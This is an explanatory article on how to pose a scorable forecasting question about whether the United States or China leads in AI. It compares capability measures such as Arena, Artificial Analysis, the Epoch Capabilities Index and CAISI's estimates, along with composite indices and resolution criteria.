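# Forecasting which country leads in AI: why capability measures disagree, and how quarterly snapshots are defined and frozen

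## What it takes to ask which country leads in AI

Governments, companies and forecasters often ask which country leads in artificial intelligence, usually comparing the United States with China. Published measurements give different answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, estimated that a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the size of the performance gap, the second which country's models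 have been at the frontier, and the third how far behind a Chinese model is in time.

American policy partly depends on which country leads in AI and by how much. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. This is an argument for export controls, and Anthropic has a stake in the outcome. The size of the gap also affects whether American companies can slow their work or hold models back without losing their lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this decision should depend on how the gap would change if they did.

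### Benchmarks, indices and frontier models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. CAISI recorded 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. As models improve, their scores cluster near the maximum and the benchmark no longer shows which model is better, which researchers call saturation.

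A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so that comparisons can outlast any one test. In Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of all the models tested on it, and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

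Some capability measures have no fixed tasks. On Arena, the platform behind Stanford HAI's claim, people vote between competing models' answers, and the votes produce chess-style ratings.

The frontier model is the highest-scoring eligible model on a given date, for the world or for one country. The gap between two countries is the distance between their frontier models. The choice of measure determines both which two models are compared and how far apart they are.

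The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outsiders can then run the model themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based chips. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access.

### How a forecasting question works

On sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, people give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcome is known. Each question has a title, usually some background, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for settling it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call the criteria the "backbone" of a question, and the site's general FAQ compares them to a legal contract, because forecasters are agreeing to a method of scoring.

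Each question has three dates. Forecasting starts on the open date, after which Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the wording because people have already made forecasts based on it. Forecasters can revise their forecasts until the closing date. On or around the resolution date, someone (on Metaculus, an administrator) compares the facts with the criteria and resolves the question as Yes or No. The question resolves instead as Ambiguous if the facts are too unclear to support an answer, or as Annulled if one of its key assumptions has failed. Forecasts are not scored in either of these cases.

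The most familiar scoring rule is the Brier score, which Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explain with an example. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gives to Yes, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Adding up the squared errors on Yes and on No gives

B = 2(p − o)²

where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 70% scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not. Metaculus builds its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is much harsher on confident mistakes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* work out that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if right and costs 2.3 if wrong.

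Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line. If someone believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

and only the first term depends on the report. It vanishes when *p* equals *q*.

The proof assumes that everyone means the same thing by *o*. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything that will happen in AI over the next year. One takes "China leads" to mean first place on Arena and gives it 40%, while the other takes it to mean first place on the Epoch index and gives it 5%. (The numbers are invented.) If the question resolves No, the first forecaster scores 0.32 and the second 0.005. The second looks far more skilled, but the scores differ only because the two forecasters guessed differently about what the question writer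 meant.

### Why "Will China lead in AI by the end of 2027?" cannot be scored

Metaculus recommends the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could say for certain whether its resolution criteria had come true. One of the site's examples of a failure is "Will the US decline as a world power?", which closely resembles the question about China. Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions on the same theme, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

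The question about China has no clear answer even for dates already past. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead and had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind those same two models. The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest American models at offensive cyber tasks. Someone who knew all of these results could still be unable to say whether China led in July 2026, and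 a clairvoyant who brought back more results of the same kind would have the same problem with a future date.

Informed observers disagree about which country leads in AI even when they look at the same numbers, so a loosely worded question leaves the decision to whoever resolves it. Loose wording can suit other questions. Good Judgment Open uses it deliberately for large events, reasoning that one or two precisely defined scenarios may miss how the event unfolds. That is reasonable for a military offensive, which most informed observers will recognise when they see it.

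A writer who wants to repair the question has seven choices to make.

1. Layer, the level at which national strength is measured: computing power, models, research output or use. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, a far wider margin than most comparisons of models show. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise treats the lead in computing power separately from the contest in model intelligence.

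2. Measure. Within the model layer, Kimi K3 was first among its rivals on one test and well behind on another in the same month.

3. Unit of the gap, which may be points, per cent or months. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of up to nine months. The first figure sounds like a tie and the second like a rout, but nobody can tell whether they conflict without knowing how many months 3% is worth.

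4. Dates. Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth by mid-September. "By the end of 2027" could mean at any moment before then, or on the last day, and a country that led for two weeks in March would satisfy only the first reading. Even the last day needs a time zone: Metaculus assumes Coordinated Universal Time unless told otherwise, Good Judgment Open uses Pacific Time, and in December these are eight hours apart.

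5. Eligible models. The best model on Arena in March 2026 was American, Claude Opus 4.6, while the best open-weight model was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A rule that admits only open-weight models would therefore have changed the leader. The writer also has to say whether previews and unreleased models count, and how a model gets its nationality. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

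6. Data version. Epoch AI fits its index to all its data at once, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In November 2026 it also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. That is small beside most gaps, but enough to reverse a close finish. Statisticians call the values published on a particular date a vintage, and the criteria have to say which vintage counts.

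7. Decision rule, which turns scores into Yes or No. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.28, a difference of 8.71 points, yet their confidence intervals overlap (151.50 to 159.37 and 139.81 to 153.20). A rule that goes by the scores alone puts the American model ahead. A rule that requires separate intervals finds no leader. Some people would not want the top model to decide the matter at all: Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets three American champions against a changing cast of dozens of strong Chinese developers, and on a count of that kind China is ahead.

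A specification is one complete set of choices. Even if each of the seven choices had only two options, there would be 2⁷, or 128, specifications, all of them fair readings of the same question.

### A question that can be scored

A snapshot is a record of the eligible models and their scores on a stated date. A snapshot set is the fixed list of snapshots used to resolve a question, often one for each quarter. Using several snapshots reduces the influence of a single well-timed release. Freezing means fixing the measure, its version, the data and the decision rule before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the answer can find another reasonable specification that gives a different one.

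Here is a small invented question that makes all seven choices.

> Will a developer based in China have the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index in at least two of the four quarterly snapshots of 2027? For each snapshot, the question writer downloads Epoch AI's public data file and stores a dated copy, at 23:59 UTC on 31 March, 30 June, 30 September and 31 December 2027. A model is eligible if the file gives it a general score and the public can already download it or use it as a service. A model's country is where its developer has its headquarters. China leads a snapshot if a Chinese model has the highest score by any margin; a tie does not count. Later revisions to the data have no effect. If Epoch AI stops publishing the file before the last snapshot, the question resolves as Annulled. Forecasting closes on 30 March 2027, and the question resolves in the first week of January 2028.

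The clairvoyant could answer this question, and so could an administrator with the four stored files, probably within the 15 minutes or so that Metaculus normally allows for resolving a question. The rule on later revisions follows Good Judgment Open's default, under which the first published figures settle a question. One drawback is that a strong model released in the last days of a quarter will probably not have its four benchmark results in time, so it will first count three months later. Forecasters can take this into account because they can read the criteria before making a forecast.

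A precise question can still be about the wrong thing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose criteria are clear but track a proxy that can differ from what people care about. Its example is a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. First place on the Epoch index is also a proxy. China could win all four snapshots in 2027 with a small fraction of America's computing power. It could also lose all four while most of the world's companies ran on Chinese open-weight models. A reader who cares about computing power or adoption needs a different question.

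## Choosing the layer: chips, models, research or use

The choice of layer often determines which country leads. The United States is ahead in computing power and frontier models, and China is ahead in electricity and robots, while the leader in research or adoption depends on the measure. The table gives common indicators from four sources. Haag's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025) compares countries for the US Federal Reserve. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects estimates of where the world's AI chips end up. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm known for its work on China, covers layers from minerals to apps. Li and Yin's *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) builds an index of the United States and China.

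| Layer | Indicator | United States | China | Leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Installed generating capacity | 1,293 GW | about 3,200 GW | China | Haag |
| Computing power | Share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | US | Epoch AI |
| Frontier models | Time behind the best model, since 2023 | none | 3 to 14 months | US | Rhodium Group |
| Research | Share of AI patents, 2023 | part of the other 30.3% | 69.7% | China | Li and Yin |
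| Adoption | Model downloads on the Hugging Face platform, 2025 | about 1.6 billion | over 2 billion | China | Rhodium Group |
| Adoption | Monthly users of the top 20 AI apps, June 2026 | over 1.4 billion | about 1.3 billion | US | Rhodium Group |
| Robots | Share of industrial robots installed in 2023 | part of the other 48.9% | 51.1% | China | Li and Yin |

### What the indicators leave out

Generating capacity limits how many data centres a country could run, and China is far from its limit. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the American projection. But Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so with Chinese hardware the same electricity would support the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. Rhodium Group thinks even that would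 be ample and expects China to run short of chips instead.

Estimates of computing power weight each chip by its performance. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. The American lead is growing, as 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. Cruder counts give different margins. In Haag's figures, the United States has 12 times as many data centres as China but only 1.6 times as many servers.

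China's total computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered. The order of the two countries is still not in doubt, because even the highest smuggling estimate would raise China's total by only about half, from a tenth of the world's computing power to perhaps a seventh.

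A national total is also a poor guide to the resources behind a country's best model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that most of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than frontier developers. Some Chinese developers rent servers abroad, and a count by location credits those servers to another country.

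For frontier models, recent estimates of China's lag fall within the range in the table. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments of three to eight months by mid-2026. Dan Wang's November essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, gives six to nine months. Some comparisons count "notable" models instead, which rewards a country for having many good developers. For 2025, Rhodium Group counts 45 American and 31 Chinese models, while Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises Stanford's index, gives 50 and 30. Neither the lag estimates nor the model counts account for the cost of running a model.

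China's lead in research now extends beyond volume. Caixin Global reports that China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that 37% of top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. MeriTalk, covering the same Stanford index, reports that American patents have more impact. All of these indicators depend on published work. Developers of frontier models increasingly keep their training code and data private, so a count of papers probably understates what American companies know.

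The choice of indicator matters most for adoption. A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which Haag cites, put AI adoption at 89% in China and 53% in the United States, yet the United States ranks highest in surveys that over-represent large firms. Estimates of US adoption in Haag's sources range from 9.4% in official business statistics to 68.8% in a Japanese government survey on generative AI. Model downloads measure copies rather than use, and leave out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. Eleven of the 20 most popular AI apps are Chinese and eight are American, but ChatGPT has almost 995 million monthly users, three times as many as the runner-up, ByteDance's Doubao. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

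Robot installations mostly reflect the size of a country's factories, and industrial robots don't necessarily use much AI. China is also strong in newer machines. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher testifying to a US House committee, noted that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He also named two American systems, Waymo and Tesla's FSD, as the recognised leaders in autonomous driving. Production counts don't measure how useful robots are, and Caixin Global reports a 12% success rate for robots in real households.

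### Why a lead at one layer need not carry over

A sevenfold lead in computing power has so far produced a lead of some months in models. Delay partly explains this, because a company has to install chips and train on them before a model appears. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attributes the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 to chips the company bought just before American sanctions took effect. Delay is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap between models should then be widening now. Rhodium Group finds that American companies outspent Chinese ones on data centres by five to one in 2022 and 2023 and by ten to one in 2025, while Chinese developers narrowed the gap in capability.

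They did it partly by making their models more efficient. Chan describes models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and models that store their parameters as less precise numbers to save memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses a technique that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient with less than 2% extra computing.

Another part is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gets some of the benefit of a training run that somebody else paid for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described large distillation campaigns against their models, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese labs including DeepSeek. Chan thinks distillation explains only some of the progress, because Chinese labs also publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. The distinction matters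 for a forecast because a follower that depends on copying can stay close behind but will find it hard to overtake.

Export controls make computing power scarce in China today, but they have also given Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain. According to figures in Chan's testimony, Chinese-made chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, a market where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese chipmakers can gain share at home without gaining share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

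The best model doesn't necessarily get the most use either. Companies increasingly keep expensive American models for difficult work and send routine tasks to cheap Chinese ones. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending with this and other measures, even as its developers used more AI. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that this shift could be weakening the American strategy of focusing on frontier models. But a free model earns its developer little money even when it is widely used, and users can switch models far more easily than they can replace hardware.

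### Does computing power or deployment decide the race?

The AI Futures Project says that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. Each country's chips are split among many companies, so any one project's advantage is smaller than five to one. In the group's scenario, China pools 10% of all the chips in a single national effort, the leading American company has 15% to 20%, and China then stays three to six months behind through 2028.

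The group considers whether energy or talent could offset a shortage of chips. It sets energy aside because a country needs power for data centres only once it has chips to put in them. It discounts talent because ideas leak between companies and researchers need computing power to test them. In its model, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times faster, so the group concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers".

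That conclusion does not follow from those two numbers. When returns diminish, the first few multiples add the most. On a simple power curve, 25 is 1,000 to the power 0.47, and 4 to the same power is 1.9, so four times the talent would nearly double the pace. The argument from leaking ideas does not have this problem.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI improves. On this view, the country with more computing power will run more AI researchers, and later more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military, so it will eventually lead in deployment too.

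Rhodium Group thinks Washington focuses on too few layers. It argues that open-weight models are turning capability into a commodity, and that lasting value will move to the networks, devices and applications that use them. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical minerals and makes more consumer electronics than the rest of the world combined, so it is well placed to supply an economy full of robots and connected machines. Chan made a similar argument in his testimony. He said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence, but that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and machines in the physical world.

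Each camp accepts part of the other's case, and much of their dispute is about timing. Rhodium Group accepts that AI agents need data centres on a scale that China will struggle to build, and that China's strategy depends on foreign markets staying open to it. The AI Futures Project accepts that China will be "in a strong position" if the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, comes in the 2030s rather than in 2027 or 2028. Someone who expects sudden progress soon has good reason to ask about chips, but there is more reason to ask about factories and customers if change will be gradual and take decades.

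### Adding the layers together

A composite index combines the layers into one score. The method has three steps.

1. Normalise. The indicators come in different units, so the index maker converts each value *x* to a common scale, usually with s = 100(x − L)/(U − L), where *L* and *U* are a low and a high reference value. These can be the lowest and highest values in the data, or anchors fixed in advance. With only two countries the first method is useless, because the leader always gets 100 and the other country 0, however close they are.
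2. Weight. Each indicator gets a share *w* of the total, and the shares add up to 1.
3. Add. The index is the sum of each score times its weight.

For countries A and B with scores *a* and *b*, the gap is

D = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

and A leads if *D* is positive. Here are some invented scores.

| | Computing power | Models | Adoption | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Country B | 40 | 75 | 70 | 80 |
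| Difference | +50 | +5 | −20 | −20 |

With equal weights, A wins by 70 to 66.25. With weights of 10%, 20%, 35% and 35%, B wins by 71.5 to 63.5. A smaller change also reverses the order. If models stay at 25%, B leads as soon as computing power counts for less than about 20%. Changing the anchors can also reverse the order, even with equal weights. If the low anchor for computing power is zero and the index maker doubles the high one, A's and B's scores at that layer fall to 45 and 20, and B wins by 61.25 to 58.75.

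Li and Yin's October 2025 index gives the United States 68.1 and China 59.4. It uses anchors, and its weights combine expert judgment with data. The published dimension scores are already multiplied by the weights, so the table below shows them divided by the weights to restore the 0 to 100 scale.

| Dimension | Weight | United States | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 56.5 | 51.5 | +5.0 |
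| Industry and economy | 20% | 74.0 | 56.0 | +18.0 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86.0 | 66.5 | +19.5 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60.2 | 58.1 | +2.1 |
| AI for science | 10% | 71.5 | 69.1 | +2.4 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89.0 | 53.0 | +36.0 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41.0 | 70.0 | −29.0 |

China leads only in social impact, which covers public acceptance and everyday use of AI, so it can move ahead overall only if that dimension gets more weight. If the other six dimensions keep their proportions, China overtakes the United States when social impact's weight reaches about 31%, three times its present level. The United States leads whatever the other weights are if social impact counts for less than about 7%, and China does if it counts for more than about 55%. With equal weights, the United States leads by 7.7 points. The American lead is fairly robust within this index, though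 someone who agrees with Rhodium Group about deployment could defend a weight of 31%.

The choice of dimensions is easier to criticize than the weights. Policy and governance supplies 3.6 points of the American lead, largely because of more mature regulation. Most people don't mean that by leading in AI. Computing power has no dimension of its own. In the industry dimension, Li and Yin stress that private AI investment in the United States was nearly 12 times China's in 2024. Haag points out that private investment is a poor measure of a state-driven economy, and cites an estimate that Chinese local-government funds put about $184 billion into AI-related firms over a decade.

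Haag argues more broadly that selecting, weighting and adding indicators can hide the measures that matter and penalise countries with a different strategy. In the four indices he compares, China ranks 2nd, 11th, 23rd and 30th. All four rank the United States above China, but by different margins. Prabhakar and colleagues chose not to combine their data on national capabilities into an index, partly because their sources define things like AI jobs differently.

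Haag still finds composite indices a useful starting point, because they draw attention to the areas worth comparing. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) defends them as a way to track a technology with many dimensions over time. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes Stanford's country index, cites OECD guidance that asks index makers to justify their choice of data and check how robust the results are. An established index also suits a forecasting question because somebody with no stake in the question has already chosen the weights. However, its data can be too old to settle a question with quarterly snapshots. When Haag compared the four indices in October 2025, the IMF's data were from 2023.

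## Choosing the capability measure: why tests rank the same models differently

A question writer who chooses frontier models as the layer must still choose a capability measure, a procedure that gives each model a score. Four measures are common in comparisons of American and Chinese models, and they use different evidence and combine it differently.

| Measure | What goes in | How the score comes out |
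|---|---|---|
| Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | Elo-type rating |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Results on a small set of benchmarks that the company chooses | Weighted average |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on dozens of benchmarks, from Epoch AI's own tests and from other sources | Item response model |
| CAISI's estimates | Results from CAISI's own test runs, some on private benchmarks | Item response model, with equal weight for each subject area |

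### Ratings from votes

On Arena, a user enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ratings follow a formula that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a 400-point advantage gives odds of ten to one. The method finds the ratings that best predict the votes. Only the differences between ratings affect the chances, so adding 100 points to every model would leave them all unchanged.

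Near parity on this measure means that voters slightly prefer one model. In March 2026 Stanford HAI recorded scores of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. With a 39-point lead, the American model gets about 56% of the votes.

Giving a model a single rating means assuming it is equally strong for every request and every voter. If programmers tend to prefer model A and novelists prefer model B, the ranking depends on how many of each vote. Voters may also favour an answer that looks good over one that is correct. Arena can adjust its ratings for style, such as length and formatting, and Stanford HAI used the adjusted ratings.

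Gaming is harder to correct for. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues warn that developers may be able to test variants of a model privately. A developer who tests ten variants and publishes the best gets a higher rating partly through luck. Singh and colleagues also found that training on more Arena-style data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect that training.

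### Averages of chosen benchmarks

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index needs much less mathematics. If *s* is a model's score on a benchmark and *w* is the weight of that benchmark, the index is

I = Σ wᵢsᵢ

In July 2026 the index had nine benchmarks. Every model takes the same tests, and anyone with the scores and weights can check the sum.

The choice of weights reflects a view about which abilities matter. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculates that 58% of the index's weight goes to short coding problems and agent tasks (jobs that a model carries out in several steps using tools). He objects that the index doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is or how much it reveals about a model. He regards the index as a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. Everyday usefulness is the better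 target for some forecasting questions.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

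score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with ability. If a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small increase in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

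The gap between two models' scores depends on the difficulty of the test. As an invented example, suppose model A has an ability of 1, model B has an ability of 0.5, and every slope is 1. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of −3, A scores 98% and B scores 97%. On a harder one with a difficulty of 0.75, A scores 56% and B scores 44%. A plain average of the two tests puts A almost seven points ahead. Adding a second test as easy as the first cuts that lead to about five points, although neither model has changed. An item response model accounts for this by estimating the difficulty of each test.

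Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can still compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks those two took. But the formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out Elo-type tests such as Arena's web development contest.

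CAISI uses a simpler form. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Every slope is 1, and the unit is a single task rather than a whole benchmark. Each of CAISI's five domains gets equal weight, and so does each benchmark within a domain.

This is Elo's formula with a task in place of the opponent. CAISI also reports its results on Elo's scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. Its ratings therefore look like Arena ratings, but they measure how many tasks a model solves rather than how often people prefer its answers.

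### Can one number summarise ability?

All four measures assume that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true and say they chose one number mainly for simplicity.

Their results give the assumption some support, because a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted abilities explain on average 81% of the variation between models. They also explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete.

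The prediction errors have a pattern, though. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted from their general ability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The reverse is true of Google's Gemini models. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

Specialisation can decide the order of two models that are close in strength, but it hardly matters when one is far stronger. Measures can also rank developers from the same country differently. xAI, an American developer, was second on Arena in March 2026 with a rating of 1,495, but its Grok 4.3 Beta, from April, scores 148.9 in Epoch AI's data, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below the leading American models.

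### Where the measures put Kimi K3

Kimi K3's mixed results in July 2026 make it a good test case.

| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Top rating | First |
| Moonshot AI's 35 benchmarks | Beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 | Behind Fable 5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | Third |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 155.5 (scaling01's estimate) | Behind at least eight American models |
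| British and American governments' preliminary cyber test | 32% on one benchmark | Well behind the newest American models |

Kimi K3's first place on Arena came in a narrow category in which people judge web pages. For Arena's broader text ranking, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported only that the model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. A forecasting question that names Arena but not the category is unclear about which ranking decides the answer.

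The 35 benchmarks come from the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Twelve involve images, twelve are agent tasks, eight are coding tests and three test knowledge. Five tests appear twice, once with tools and once without, and Moonshot AI built three of the benchmarks itself. As scaling01 points out, the list has no long-context tests, no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics.

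Counting wins also ignores their size. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 benchmarks and lost on 14. Excluding benchmarks where the two were less than a point apart, it won 14 and lost 12. Moonshot AI itself said in its announcement that Kimi K3 trailed both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overall.

Test settings also affected the comparison. Moonshot AI used different harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands, for different models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, the launch table put Kimi K3 ahead of Fable 5 by 88.3 to 84.6. A later model card, also titled Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which removes nearly all of the lead. Kimi K3 also won on SWE-Marathon, by 42 to 35, but on 35% of the tasks Fable 5 hit fallbacks, in which Anthropic's usage policy blocks a request and a weaker Claude model answers instead.

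Moonshot AI's own harness doesn't seem to have raised Kimi K3's scores much. On the coding test DeepSWE, the model scored 67.5 with that harness and 67.3 with a neutral one. On Moonshot AI's in-house coding benchmark, it did slightly better with Anthropic's harness than with Moonshot AI's.

Scores can differ widely between versions of the same test. On AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, Moonshot AI reported 30.8% for Kimi K3 using a public subset of the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own implementation and reported 53%. Kimi K3 came first both times, so a forecast about which model would rank first would resolve the same way on either version, but a forecast about whether it would reach 50% would not.

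On the full Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was about three points ahead and GPT-5.6 Sol about two. The emphasis on agents and coding suits Kimi K3, which was second only to Fable 5 on the company's private benchmark of office work. (After later changes to the index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* page showed 44 for the same model.)

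Before Epoch AI had given Kimi K3 an index score, scaling01 estimated one in two ways. He first converted the model's 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to Epoch's scale, using the usual relationship between the two indices, and got 158.3, the same as Claude Opus 4.8's score. He then applied Epoch's method directly to the available benchmark results and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The second estimate is lower partly because the Intelligence Index result did not reflect FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 did poorly, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, an older American model.

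Errors in FrontierMath probably don't explain that result, because Epoch AI's corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Kimi K3's estimate of 155.5 is provisional, since it mixes Epoch AI's first results with some of Moonshot AI's. It would make Kimi K3 the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's summer data, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2 but below Fable 5 at 161.0.

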